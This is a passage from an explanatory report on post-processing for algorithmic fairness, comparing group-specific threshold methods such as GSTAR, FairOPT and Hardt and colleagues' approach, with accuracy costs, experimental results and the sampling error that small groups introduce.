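As *t* increases, group 1's approval rate minus group 2's never rises, so the search can repeatedly test the middle of the range of possible values and discard the half that cannot contain the answer. It stops at the value of *t* closest to zero that brings the gap within the slack. If the gap is already within the slack at *t* = 0, the cutoffs stay at 50%. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of records, so a million records take about 20 rounds, each with one pass through the data.

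This doesn't work for three or more groups, because one number no longer determines all the cutoffs. Six groups would need five numbers, so there is no single range to halve. Searching over a common centre still works, because one rate has only one centre however many groups there are.

### GSTAR

The lender may also prefer to penalise a gap instead of setting a limit on it, and to use only fixed thresholds. Jang, Shi and Wang (2021), in *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification*, do this with a method called GSTAR. It first fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores, separately for the truly positive and the truly negative people in each group. Two groups need four such curves. GSTAR then no longer needs the individual records, because the area under a curve to the right of a threshold gives the TPR or the FPR. For equalised odds, it looks for the thresholds that minimise

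(share of wrong decisions)² + λ × [(difference in TPR)² + (difference in FPR)²],

where a larger λ puts more weight on closing the gap. The squared terms contain products of the two groups' rates, so the best threshold for one group depends on the other's.

GSTAR deals with this by updating the thresholds in turn. It starts both at a probability of 50%. Then it holds one still and changes the other by an amount Δ, which for equal opportunity is

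Δ = −(αη + λβε) / (α² + λβ²).

Here η is the current share of wrong decisions and ε is the current difference in TPR. α and β are the rates at which η and ε change as the threshold moves. The formula gives the exact best step if both change linearly with the threshold, so the user doesn't have to choose a step size. GSTAR repeats the two updates until the thresholds settle. Jang and colleagues prove that the thresholds do settle, under some technical conditions, if they start close enough to the best ones. Each update is quick however many records there are, so most of the computing time goes to the single pass through the data at the start.

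One of their four tests uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, and a model that predicts whether a photo is labelled "attractive". The groups are men and women. GSTAR raised the cutoff to about 65% for the group the model favoured and lowered it to about 35% for the other. The gap in TPR fell from 28.2 to 1.8 points and the gap in FPR from 23.5 to 1.4 points, while accuracy fell by 2.2%.

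Jang and colleagues tested GSTAR on only two groups at a time and left larger numbers to future work. The penalty would be easy to extend. With 60 groups, comparing every pair on both rates would add 3,540 squared differences to the objective, and comparing each group with a common centre would add 120. Fitting the curves would be harder, because 60 groups need 120 of them. Jang and colleagues report that GSTAR's thresholds are poor when there are too few records to fit a curve, or when the model is so confident that its scores pile up at the extremes.

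### A swarm of candidate thresholds

A method in Chen, Shahverdi and colleagues (2020), *Transparency Tools for Fairness in AI (Luskin)*, works directly on the records, and its formula covers any number of groups. It looks for the thresholds that maximise

accuracy − λ × [sum over groups 2 to *K* of the absolute differences from group 1 in TPR and in FPR].

Accuracy measured on real records changes in jumps as a threshold moves, so there is no slope to follow. Chen and colleagues therefore use particle swarm optimisation, a general technique for such problems. It starts with many candidate solutions, called particles, each a complete list of *K* thresholds. In the standard version, each particle's move in a round combines its previous move, a step towards the best thresholds it has found so far, and a step towards the best thresholds any particle has found. Random numbers set the sizes of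 the two steps. Users typically stop after a fixed number of rounds or when the best result stops improving. Chen and colleagues don't specify their update or stopping rule. A swarm can also settle on thresholds that are not the best.

They tested the method on COMPAS records for black and white defendants only, 6,150 in all. They trained the models on 60% of the records, chose the thresholds on 20% and measured the results on the remaining 20%. For a logistic regression model, the results were:

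| | One threshold of 0.5 | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, white defendants | 0.5 | 0.503 |
| Threshold, black defendants | 0.5 | 0.588 |
| TPR, white / black | 40.7% / 71.6% | 40.1% / 44.5% |
| FPR, white / black | 17.8% / 33.7% | 16.0% / 14.7% |
| Accuracy | 67.9% | 66.2% |

The threshold for white defendants hardly moved, so nearly all of the change came from raising the threshold for black defendants. The model flagged far fewer black defendants who did not reoffend, and also missed many more who did.

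This objective can be optimised without a swarm because each group is compared only with group 1. Once group 1's threshold is fixed, the lender can choose each of the other thresholds separately. With 100 candidates per group, that takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 steps for each group after the first. Six groups take 50,000 steps instead of 10¹², and the result is certain to be the best one on the grid.

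With three or more groups, comparing each group only with group 1 leaves out the differences between the other groups. If group 2's TPR is 5 points above group 1's and group 3's is 5 points below, the formula includes the two 5-point differences but not the 10-point difference between groups 2 and 3. The result can therefore depend on which group the user puts first.

### FairOPT and sixty groups

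The method with the most groups is FairOPT, from Jung, Fuertes-Panizo and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection*. It sets thresholds for software that estimates the probability that an AI wrote a text. It sorts texts by length (three categories), writing style (five labels from a personality classifier), formality (formal or informal) and tone (positive or negative), which makes 3 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 60 groups. Jung and colleagues chose the thresholds on 19,117 texts and tested them on another 4,779.

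FairOPT starts every group at the same threshold, such as 0.5, and gives each group a loss:

loss = −accuracy + κ × (the amount by which the F1 score falls short of a minimum).

The F1 score combines precision and TPR, and κ sets how much a shortfall matters. In each round, FairOPT measures a group's loss slightly above and slightly below its current threshold. It estimates the slope from the difference and moves the threshold a step in the direction that lowers the loss. The search stops after a maximum number of rounds, or earlier if every group meets minimum levels of accuracy and F1, every gap is within a limit (0.2, for example) and the thresholds have almost stopped moving.

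The update takes little computation because each group's step uses only its own texts, so sixty groups take sixty times as much work as one. But the gaps between the groups' error rates affect only when the search stops. Each step improves a group's own accuracy and F1, and nothing in it brings the error rates closer together. If the gaps stay large, the search runs until the last round and returns the thresholds it has reached.

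The gaps did shrink in the tests, which covered nine detectors, but they were still very large:

| Gap between the highest and lowest group | Threshold of 0.5 for all | FairOPT |
|---|---|---|
| Share of texts flagged as AI-written | 97.3 points | 67.7 points |
| FPR | 94.7 points | 43.1 points |
| Equalised odds | 85.0 points | 63.8 points |
| Precision | 91.3 points | 73.3 points |
| Average of FPR and false negative rate | 75.1 points | 58.5 points |

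These numbers may be unreliable because some of them are inconsistent. Jung and colleagues define the equalised odds gap as the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap, but in the column for a threshold of 0.5 it is smaller than the FPR gap. Their summary gives the loss of accuracy as less than 0.1%, but their main results show a fall from 63.8% to 63.4%. In a breakdown by dataset, also with 60 groups, accuracy is about 90%, with changes between −0.8 and +0.4 points.

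It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from having separate thresholds. In a version with 15 groups, FairOPT's thresholds all lie between 0.970 and 0.998. Jung and colleagues compare FairOPT with single thresholds of 0.5 and 0.287, so most of the change is a much higher threshold for every group. A higher threshold flags fewer texts, which lowers the FPR in every group and can shrink the gap even if all groups share the same threshold. The small differences between thresholds could still matter if the detector's scores cluster near 1. A comparison with a single threshold of about 0.98 would have shown how much the separate thresholds contribute.

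### Crossing attributes

The number of groups multiplies with each demographic attribute, as it does with Jung and colleagues' text features. Six races, two sexes and five age bands make 60 intersectional groups. Equalised odds then involves 120 rates, a TPR and an FPR for each group. Adding a two-valued attribute, such as disability status, doubles both numbers.

The lender can avoid this by treating the attributes separately, which Xian and Zhao's framework allows. That leaves 6 + 2 + 5 = 13 overlapping groups and 26 error rates. But this can miss large gaps. Suppose four groups have equal numbers of truly positive people, and the TPR is 90% for young women and older men but 70% for young men and older women. Women, men, younger people and older people all have a TPR of 80%, so checking each attribute separately would show no gap.

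A grid search is fast even with many groups. With 60 groups and 1,000 targets, it takes 60,000 steps plus the time to sort the scores, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. Ten thousand groups would take ten million steps, which is still manageable. Only a joint search, which tries every combination of the groups' thresholds, becomes impossible, and the usual fairness conditions don't require one.

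The lender runs out of data much sooner. If it has 10,000 labelled records and 60 groups of equal size, each group has about 167 records. With a base rate of 10%, about 17 of them are truly positive, so moving the threshold past one of these changes the TPR by about 6 points. A grid with steps of 0.1 points is far finer than a group this small can support. FairOPT's test data have the same problem, with an average of 80 texts per group. About half are human-written, so one extra false positive raises a group's FPR by about 2.5 points.

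Real groups also differ in size. Suppose one race makes up 2% of the 10,000 applicants, half of them are women, and those women are split evenly across five age bands. Each band then has 20 women, and at the same base rate two of them are truly positive. A fixed threshold can only give them a TPR of 0%, 50% or 100%. ThresholdOptimizer would still reach a target of 80% exactly by choosing at random between two thresholds, but that TPR would be based on the scores of two people.

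## How much accuracy is lost, compared with other ways of equalising error rates?

Hardt and colleagues put a price on several rules in their credit data. Their lender breaks even at an 82% chance of repaying, as it would if it earned $18 on each good loan and lost $82 on each bad one. It earns the most by giving each group whichever threshold is most profitable there, with no fairness condition. The other rules keep only part of that profit:

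| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

A single threshold loses only 0.7%, because a given score means slightly different things in different groups. If a score meant exactly the same in every group, the break-even score would be the same for everyone, and a single threshold would lose nothing.

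Under equal opportunity, the lender has to lower the threshold in groups where few good borrowers qualify and raise it in the others. Small changes lose little money, because a borrower with a 78% chance of repaying loses the lender $4 on average, while one with a 50% chance loses it $32. Demographic parity costs the lender more than four times as much as equal opportunity, because the groups repay at different rates and equalising approval rates moves the thresholds much further from the break-even point. It also makes it easier for Black people who would repay to get a loan than for others who would repay, which reverses the original problem.

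Equalised odds loses a lot of accuracy because it holds every group to the level of the least predictable one, so the lender can no longer use the score's better accuracy for white borrowers. The lender also approves loans more cautiously, so good borrowers in all groups find it slightly harder to get one.

A better score would reduce the loss from equal opportunity and equalised odds, and a perfect score would remove it. The percentages depend on how Hardt and colleagues defined default. They counted anyone who fell 90 days behind on any account. At the usual cutoff score of 620, 18% of people did so, but only about 2% would default on a particular new loan. They chose the broader measure because it shows the difference between the rules more clearly, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for predicting a real lender's losses.

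All four rules start from the same finished score. The lender might lose less if it trained a new model to satisfy equalised odds from the start, but researchers have disagreed since 2017 about whether it would.

### Why a good score should be enough

The case for thresholds rests on Hardt and colleagues' theorem about ideal scores, which equal each person's true chance of repaying. To see why the theorem holds, suppose a more sophisticated rule uses the whole credit file and satisfies equalised odds. Suppose also that it approves 70% of the people in one group who have a 60% chance of repaying.

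If a cleverer rule approves 70% of the people in a group who have a given score, the lender can match it by approving a random 70% of them. Nothing in the file separates good borrowers from bad ones at that score, so both rules approve the same number of each on average. Doing this at every score in every group gives the same error rates and the same loss. The best rule based only on score and group is therefore at least as good as the cleverer rule, and it uses thresholds, randomised where necessary.

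With a real score, some people who score 60% are better risks than others, and a rule that sees the whole file could pick them out. The theorem limits the added loss to 2√2 × *d*, where *d* measures how far the real score is from the ideal one. The proof has three steps:

1. At any threshold, the real score's FPR and TPR are each within *d* of the ideal ones, so the two points on the ROC graph are at most √2 × *d* apart.
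2. Two groups that are each this close to the ideal solution share a point within 2*d* of it.
3. If no mistake costs more than 1, the loss changes by at most √2 times the distance moved.

Hardt and colleagues wrote the proof for two groups, but the idea extends to any number. Every group can reach the point with an FPR *d* higher and a TPR *d* lower than in the ideal solution, so all groups can have the same error rates.

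The guarantee is only useful for very good scores. If *d* is 1 percentage point, the lender makes at most 2.8 more wrong decisions per 100 people than the best possible fair rule would. If *d* is 5 points, the limit rises to 14. *d* is also taken from the group where the score performs worst, so a score that is nearly ideal for 98% of applicants and poor for the other 2% has a large *d*.

### A case where thresholds fail

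Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed a case in which correcting a finished model does very badly. In lending terms, with one choice of numbers, half of all applicants repay. Group J contains 90% of the people who repay and 10% of those who default, and everyone else is in group K. The lender also knows whether each applicant has a clean payment record, which 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters have, whatever their group. The true chances of repaying are:

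| | Clean record | No clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Group J | 97% | 69% |
| Group K | 31% | 3% |

If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the most accurate decisions are to approve everyone in group J and refuse everyone in group K. These decisions depend only on group membership, and 10% of them are wrong. A correction that uses only the decision and the group cannot distinguish people within a group, so to equalise the error rates it must give everyone the same chance of a loan, and half its decisions are wrong. Approving everyone with a clean record would satisfy equalised odds with 20% of decisions wrong.

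This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the correction started from yes-or-no decisions and not from an ideal score. A lender with the four percentages in the table could set thresholds of 80% for group J and 20% for group K, which would approve exactly the people with clean records. It is therefore useful to keep the scores as well as the decisions.

Scores don't always solve the problem. In a second example, Woodworth and colleagues limit the model to a simple form that can use only one of the two facts. It uses the group, which is slightly more informative, so its scores contain nothing about payment records and no thresholds can recover that information. The corrected predictions then have an average squared error of 0.25, the same as guessing 50% for everyone, while a fair model of the same simple form would have an error of at most 0.16.

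Woodworth and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be part of the training, though their own method also corrects the model afterwards. It trains a model on half the data under an approximate fairness condition, then uses the other half to adjust the model's decisions and reduce the remaining gap in error rates.

Later theoretical work narrowed the disagreement. Xian and Zhao cite Globus-Harris and colleagues, who found in 2023 that post-processing can match training with a fairness condition if the score is multicalibrated. A score is multicalibrated if its predictions are right on average in each group and in the many smaller sets of people that the competing models could single out. The model that ignores payment records is not multicalibrated, because it gives everyone in group J a 90% chance of repaying, but the true figure is 69% for those without a clean record.

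### Testing 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt looked at whether such failures happen with real data. They argued that earlier comparisons had often been biased against thresholds in two ways. Researchers required thresholds to equalise error rates exactly but allowed other methods a gap of several points. They also started the methods from different underlying models, so a new method could appear better only because its model was better.

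"Unprocessing" is meant to solve both problems. Suppose an ordinary model is 80% accurate with a 30-point gap in error rates between groups, and a model trained for fairness is 77% accurate with a 10-point gap, so neither is better on both counts. Unprocessing keeps the second model's scores but gives each group the threshold that makes decisions most accurate, ignoring fairness. If this raises its accuracy to 79%, its scores are still slightly worse than the ordinary model's. Setting a separate threshold for each group on the ordinary model should then give at least 77% accuracy with a 10-point gap.

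Cruz and Hardt used four common types of model: gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They trained each type with no fairness method and with up to five others. Two of those change the data and three build a fairness condition into the training. This gave 20 combinations, and the experiment had four steps:

1. Train 50 versions of each combination with randomly chosen settings, which makes 1,000 models per task.
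2. Unprocess all 1,000 on a validation set (records kept out of the training) and pick the most accurate, whatever its gap.
3. Compute the best thresholds for that one model at every level of slack, in steps of one point, with the linear program described earlier.
4. Compare the results with the 1,000 original models on a further set of held-out data.

The main data came from the 2018 American Community Survey, a large US census survey. The five tasks were to predict income, commuting time, public health insurance, moving house and employment, and each had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records. The groups were the four largest racial categories, labelled white, black, Asian and other. Cruz and Hardt repeated all five tasks with only white and black people, and added a medical survey with three groups. They trained 11,000 models in total.

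In every case, thresholds on the most accurate model matched or beat the accuracy of all the other models at every size of gap, within the margin of error. The fairness-trained models also varied widely in how large a gap they left, whereas a lender using thresholds can choose the allowed gap directly. Solving for the thresholds usually took a few seconds, while one of the strongest fairness training methods took about ten times as long as training the ordinary model.

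Fairness training may still be useful. The most accurate model always used gradient boosting, but on three of the five census tasks with four groups, that model had also used a fairness method before Cruz and Hardt unprocessed it. The fairness method had produced better scores in those cases. They suggest that the extra computing may explain this, and they cite other work in which fairness conditions improved learning from mislabelled data. A lender could reasonably try such methods, keep the model with the best scores and then set thresholds on it.

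Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023) also found, in *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions*, that the underlying model matters a great deal. They compared close to 400 variations on ten datasets, and an ordinary gradient-boosting model was often both more accurate and fairer than neural networks with fairness methods. However, they measured fairness by whether a score means the same in every group, not by whether error rates are equal.

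### What the experiment leaves open

On the income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 38 points with four groups and 16 points with two. With two groups, the most accurate model's gap was below 10 points on each of the other four tasks, and below 1 point on two of them. Tests with only two groups can make equalising error rates look much easier than it is.

Four large groups are still a mild test, since Cruz and Hardt left out the smaller racial categories and nearly all their tasks had hundreds of thousands of records or more. Their one smaller dataset, the medical survey with 49,075 people, gave results in the same direction but with wide margins of error. They note that scores may be further from ideal on small datasets and ask for more research on when thresholds stop being the best choice. Their results therefore provide little evidence about 60 intersectional groups with a few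 hundred records each.

Hsu and colleagues also point out that methods applied during training often need group data only at that stage. A lender that isn't allowed to use group membership in each decision can therefore still use these methods, but not the separate thresholds that performed best in the comparison.

All six datasets were tables of facts about people, such as age and education. Cruz and Hardt think thresholds worked well because gradient boosting produces nearly ideal scores on such data. They left tests on images and text to future work.

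### Images

In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) tested thresholds on photos of faces and on chest X-rays. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained neural networks, ten in this study. In one task, the networks predicted from a photo whether someone was at least 40, and the groups were men and women. The ensemble was 2.2 points more accurate than its average member, but its TPR gap was 1.7 points wider.

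Schweighofer and colleagues then set separate thresholds with a slack of 5 points. The ensemble kept its accuracy, while the individual networks lost some, probably because the ensemble's scores were better calibrated and so gave each group a clear best threshold. For a single network, any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 gave about the same accuracy, and the best one varied from run to run. This fits the theory that thresholds work well when the scores are good. But the study had only two groups per task and no models trained for fairness, so it doesn't repeat Cruz and Hardt's comparison.

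*FAIR-SIGHT* (2025) compares a post-processing method with two methods that require retraining, on celebrity photos. The post-processing method reached an accuracy of 91.8%, against 90.8% and 91.1% for the other two, and had the smallest gap on the study's main error-rate measure. However, the differences are small, and the method adjusts scores in a more complicated way than group thresholds do. The gap between the two groups' listed TPRs also grew, from 6.0 points in the unadjusted model to 6.5 points after the adjustment.

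### Text and language models

*Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), from Google DeepMind, reports a less favourable result for post-processing. The researchers used PaLM 2, a language model, to detect toxic comments. When asked only whether a comment was toxic, the model wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned Muslims 1.89 times as often as those that mentioned Christians. The ratio for comments that mentioned Jewish people was 1.48, and asking the model to be fair did not reliably fix these disparities.

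They then trained a small classifier on the model's internal representation of each comment. Building a fairness penalty into that training generally gave a better balance of fairness and performance than correcting the scores afterwards. The researchers considered it infeasible to know the group when the system makes a decision, so they made the correction by training a second model and adding its output to the first model's scores. The result is good evidence against that kind of correction in this setting, but it doesn't test group thresholds.

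Xian and Zhao also assumed that the group is unknown at the time of the decision. Their text task was to predict which of 28 occupations a person had from a short biography, with men and women as the groups. On their text and tabular data, training with a fairness condition was sometimes more accurate than post-processing, but it usually couldn't shrink the gap as far. They attribute this to the difficulty of the training, since one method has to retrain a model dozens of times and another trains two networks against each other, which is unstable.

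*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* shows that the results of post-processing depend on the predictions being adjusted. The researchers applied one method, LinearPost, to three sets of income predictions. These came from the answers of Llama 3.1, an open language model, from a simple model trained on the original data table, and from another simple model trained on Llama's internal representations. With fewer than 1,000 training records, Llama's answers gave the best results, but they stopped improving as the data grew, and the other two sets overtook them. The researchers also warn that a language model's predictions are unlikely to be ideal in practice, so adjusting them afterwards can leave useful information unused.

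Researchers still disagree about which approach loses the least accuracy. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), an overview, says that building fairness into training typically gives the best trade-off because it optimises accuracy and fairness together. Cruz and Hardt's experiments contradict this for large tabular datasets. The image and text studies differ too much from theirs to settle the question for other kinds of data.

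Combining fairness-constrained training with post-processing doesn't seem to help much. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) tested this on two tabular datasets, one of them the census income data. The researchers trained a model with a fairness condition until the gap fell to a set level, then used post-processing to reduce it further. The combination did slightly better than either method alone in a few cases, but its results generally fell between the two.

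## How reliable is a threshold set from a small group?

Hardt and colleagues ignore sampling error by assuming that the lender knows the exact share of the population in every combination of decision, group and outcome (the joint distribution). With two groups, two outcomes and a yes-or-no decision, there are only eight such shares.

That is reasonable for the large national sample of credit scores, but it fails when a group has few people with one of the outcomes. A lender with records on only 20 good borrowers in a group can find a threshold that approves 16 of them (80%), but the same threshold may approve 65% or 90% of the group's good borrowers in future. This can happen even if the model is excellent and nothing about the applicants changes.

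### Which people to count

A TPR is a share of truly positive people, so its precision depends on how many of them the group has. Likewise, the precision of an FPR depends on the number of truly negative people. The group's total size can therefore be misleading. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) lists both counts for several public datasets. In the hospital data, a positive is a diabetes patient who returned to hospital within 30 days, and in the mortgage data it is an approved application.

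| Test data and group | Records | Truly positive | Truly negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, Asian | 141 | 13 | 128 |
| Hospital, Hispanic | 448 | 43 | 405 |
| Hospital, African American | 3,841 | 461 | 3,380 |
| Income survey, American Indian or Pacific Islander | 509 | 124 | 385 |
| Mortgages, Pacific Islander | 299 | 267 | 32 |

The Hispanic patients and the American Indian or Pacific Islander respondents are similar in number, but the second group has almost three times as many positives. Among Pacific Islander mortgage applicants, negatives are scarce, so a lender could estimate the group's TPR fairly well but its FPR only roughly.

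Even the number of positives can overstate how much information a group's data contain. Of the 19,938 hospital stays in the test data, 9,206 belong to patients who appear more than once, and two stays by the same patient provide less information than one stay each by two patients. When Zhang and Chu accounted for this, their margins of error grew by a factor of up to 1.7.

### How far off the true positive rate can be

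Suppose a group has 19 truly positive people on record, and the lender sets the threshold at the fourth-lowest of their scores. The 19 scores divide the scale into 20 intervals, and the next truly positive applicant is equally likely to fall into any of them. Sixteen intervals lie above the threshold, so this applicant has an 80% chance of approval.

That 80% is an average over all the sets of 19 people the lender might have had on record. The lender has only one such set, and the threshold it gives may have a TPR well above or below 80%. We can work out how much the TPR varies in three steps.

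1. Replace each person's score with *u*, the share of all truly positive people in the group who score lower. If no two people have the same score, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, however the model's scores are spread.
2. A threshold at a person with share *u* has a TPR of 1 − *u*, because everyone above that person gets a positive decision.
3. For the *k*th-lowest of *n* people to have share *u*, *k* − 1 people must fall below *u* and *n* − *k* above it. The probability of this is proportional to *u*ᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − *u*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which is the formula for a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1.

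The threshold's TPR on new people therefore follows a Beta distribution with parameters *n* − *k* + 1 and *k*. If its average is the target τ, then

standard deviation = √[τ(1 − τ) / (*n* + 2)].

This result comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses past cases to set a cutoff so that a chosen share of future cases falls on the right side of it. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits the formula to Vladimir Vovk, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance. Li, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *FaiREE*, apply the same distribution to group thresholds for equal opportunity. For a target of 80%, it gives:

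| Truly positive people on record | Standard deviation of the TPR | Range that holds 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.5 points | 61% to 94% |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 74% to 85% |
| 2,000 | 0.9 points | 78% to 82% |

Halving the error takes about four times as many people. If a hospital used the records above to set thresholds for a TPR of 80%, the standard deviation would be 10.3 points for Asian patients, 6.0 for Hispanic patients and 1.9 for African American patients. The same formula applies to FPRs, with truly negative people in place of truly positive ones. For Pacific Islander mortgage applicants and a target FPR of 20%, the standard deviation would be 6.9 points.

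Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, proves that the distribution depends only on the target and the number of past cases, not on the model's accuracy. A more accurate model would let the lender reach a TPR of 80% with fewer false positives, but it would not make the lender any more certain of reaching 80%.

Extra data on other groups does little to make a small group's threshold more reliable. Suppose the lender sets one threshold from 20 good borrowers in a small group and another from 2,000 in a large group. The two TPRs are equal on the calibration data but differ by about 7 points on average on new applicants. With two million good borrowers in the large group, the average gap would still be about 7 points, because nearly all of it comes from the small group.

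The formula assumes that no two people have the same score and that new applicants come from the same population as the people on record. If there are ties, and the lender approves everyone who ties with the threshold, the TPR tends to be higher than the formula implies. If new applicants come from a different population, this adds error that no number of old records would remove.

### Curves that look too good

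Equalised odds needs more data because the lender has to estimate each group's whole ROC curve, not just one point on it. When a group is small, its estimated curve tends to be too high.

As an extreme example, suppose the scores in one group are pure noise, so the true ROC curve is the diagonal, and the lender has records on only one positive person and one negative person. Half the time, the positive person has the higher score, and the estimated curve shows a perfect model, with a TPR of 100% at an FPR of 0%. The other half of the time, the positive person has the lower score and the estimated curve dips below the diagonal, but the exact method replaces dents with straight lines, which restores the diagonal. The estimated curve is therefore either correct or far too optimistic.

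The error is much smaller with hundreds of people, but it still tends to make the achievable rates look better than they are, because bridging the dents in the ROC curve removes chance dips but keeps chance bumps. This is one way a threshold can be overfitted. The lender picks an FPR and a TPR that seem achievable for a small group, then gets worse rates on new members of that group.

### When exact equality is impossible

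Small counts also limit which rates a group can have. Woodworth and colleagues give an example with two truly positive people in one group and three in the other. A rule without randomness can approve none, one or both of the positives in the first group, so that group's TPR is 0%, 50% or 100%. The second group's is 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The two groups can therefore have equal TPRs only at 0% or 100%.

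If the counts of truly negative people are also two and three, the same applies to the FPR. The lender can then satisfy equalised odds exactly only by approving everyone, refusing everyone or, if the score allows it, getting every decision right or every decision wrong. Larger counts don't necessarily solve the problem. Groups with 20 and 21 positives can still match their TPRs only at 0% and 100%, and groups with 50 and 60 only at multiples of 10%.

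Randomised thresholds can still make the rates on record match exactly, but they tell the lender nothing more about the group's other members.

Woodworth and colleagues conclude that a finite sample cannot guarantee exact equality in the population, and they aim for a gap no larger than a chosen slack. They measure this gap in TPRs and FPRs, not in shares of the whole population, which matters for small groups. If a group's good borrowers make up 0.5% of all applicants, a lender could refuse all of them, reducing the group's TPR to zero, and change the share of applicants who are refused by at most half a percentage point.

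### What happens with many groups

The comparisons so far have involved two groups. With more groups, the usual measure of the gap gets larger by chance alone, because it is the highest rate minus the lowest.

Suppose every group has a true TPR of 80%, and the lender measures each group's TPR on 50 truly positive people. The standard deviation of a measured TPR is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. On average, the gap between the highest and lowest measured TPR is 1.13 times this standard deviation for two groups, 2.53 times for six and 3.08 times for ten.

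| Groups, each with a true TPR of 80% | Average measured gap |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points |
| 6 | 14 points |
| 10 | 17 points |
| 60 | 26 points |
| 100 | 28 points |

The true gap is zero in every row, but a lender that had promised to keep the gap within 10 points would appear to break its promise about one time in six with two groups, and more than nine times in ten with ten groups.

These figures hold each group at 50 positives. In practice, the lender usually has a fixed number of records, so dividing them into more groups makes each group smaller and the chance gap larger. With 500 truly positive people in total, the average chance gap is about 3 points if they form two groups and 17 if they form ten.

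Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, tested six summaries of the differences between groups, including the gap and the ratio between the highest and lowest values. They divided 5,000 simulated people into between 5 and 150 groups. Every summary overstated the true differences, and the overstatement grew with the number of groups. A company that checks its model across 15 age groups and 40 language groups could therefore conclude that the model is less fair across languages than across ages, even when the true differences are the same.

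They show that one summary, the variance of the rates across groups, has an error that is easy to correct:

average measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups' rates.

The lender can estimate the last term from the number of people in each group and subtract it. Getting a margin of error is harder. A common approach is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing records, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the result changes. But the records already contain one round of chance variation, and redrawing them adds another, so the redrawn groups differ from each other even more than the original groups did.

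Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people, each group with a true rate of 80%, so the true variance between groups was zero. In 1,000 repetitions, the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never included zero. Subtracting the sampling variance once didn't fix this, because bootstrap resampling adds a second round of noise to that of the original sample. Intervals that allowed for both rounds included zero 99.7% of the time.

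The correction also changed the conclusion for a real dataset. Lum and colleagues trained a model on 70% of the 48,842 people in the Adult census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, and tested it on the rest. The smallest of the eight age groups made up about 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people. The ordinary intervals showed clear differences in TPR between races and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero, so the data can't show whether the model treats the groups equally.

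### A noisy threshold and a noisy audit

Small groups cause two problems that people often confuse. If a lender sets a threshold from too few records, its true error rate can differ from the target, which affects real applicants. An auditor who tests a threshold on too few people can also get a wrong estimate of its error rate, even when the threshold is fine.

The two errors add up in any real test. If *n* is the number of truly positive people used to set the threshold and *m* is the number used to test it, the measured TPR follows a Beta-binomial distribution, as *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains. The Beta part comes from setting the threshold and the binomial part from testing it. The variance of the measured TPR is

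τ(1 − τ) × (*n* + *m* + 1) / [*m* × (*n* + 2)].

For a target of 80%, the standard deviations are:

| Positives used to set the threshold | Positives used to test it | True TPR | Measured TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 8.5 points | 8.6 points |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.9 points | 9.0 points |
| 200 | 200 | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |
| 20 | 20 | 8.5 points | 12.2 points |

In the first two rows, an auditor would often measure a TPR 9 points away from the target. In the first row, the threshold's true TPR is that far off, so the lender should collect more calibration data. In the second, the threshold is almost exactly right, so the lender should keep it and test it on more people.

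Both problems also grow with the number of groups. Suppose the lender has ten groups and sets each threshold from 50 truly positive people, again with a target of 80%. The gap on the calibration data is zero by construction, but the real gap across all future applicants averages about 17 points. If an auditor tests the thresholds on 50 new positives per group, the measured gap averages about 24 points. A larger test would bring it down towards 17 points but no further. If the lender reset the thresholds using the test records, those records would become calibration data, and the next audit would need new ones.

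Some groups are too small for any audit to be informative. Narla (2026) tested a model on COMPAS data that included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant (*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*). The measured equalised-odds gap was 100 points, but it fell to 29.6 when Narla left those two groups out. A rate measured on one person is always 0% or 100%, so a gap that includes a one-person group is likely to be very large whatever the model does.

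*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how extreme a group's results must be, given its size, to count as evidence of unequal treatment. Suppose a lender refuses half of all applicants. The probability that it would refuse all four members of a small group by chance is 1/16, or about 6%, which doesn't meet the usual 5% standard. By that standard, no result from four people could show that the group is at a disadvantage. With five people, the probability falls to about 3%, which meets the standard.

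The usual formula for a margin of error can hide this problem. It is based on √[rate × (1 − rate) / number of people], which is zero if the measured rate is 0% or 100%. If a lender approves all three of a group's good borrowers, the measured TPR is 100% and the formula gives a margin of error of zero. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) warns that a few tiny groups like this can dominate a fairness measure. The "resolution limit" is the point at which the uncertainty in a measured difference is larger than the difference itself.

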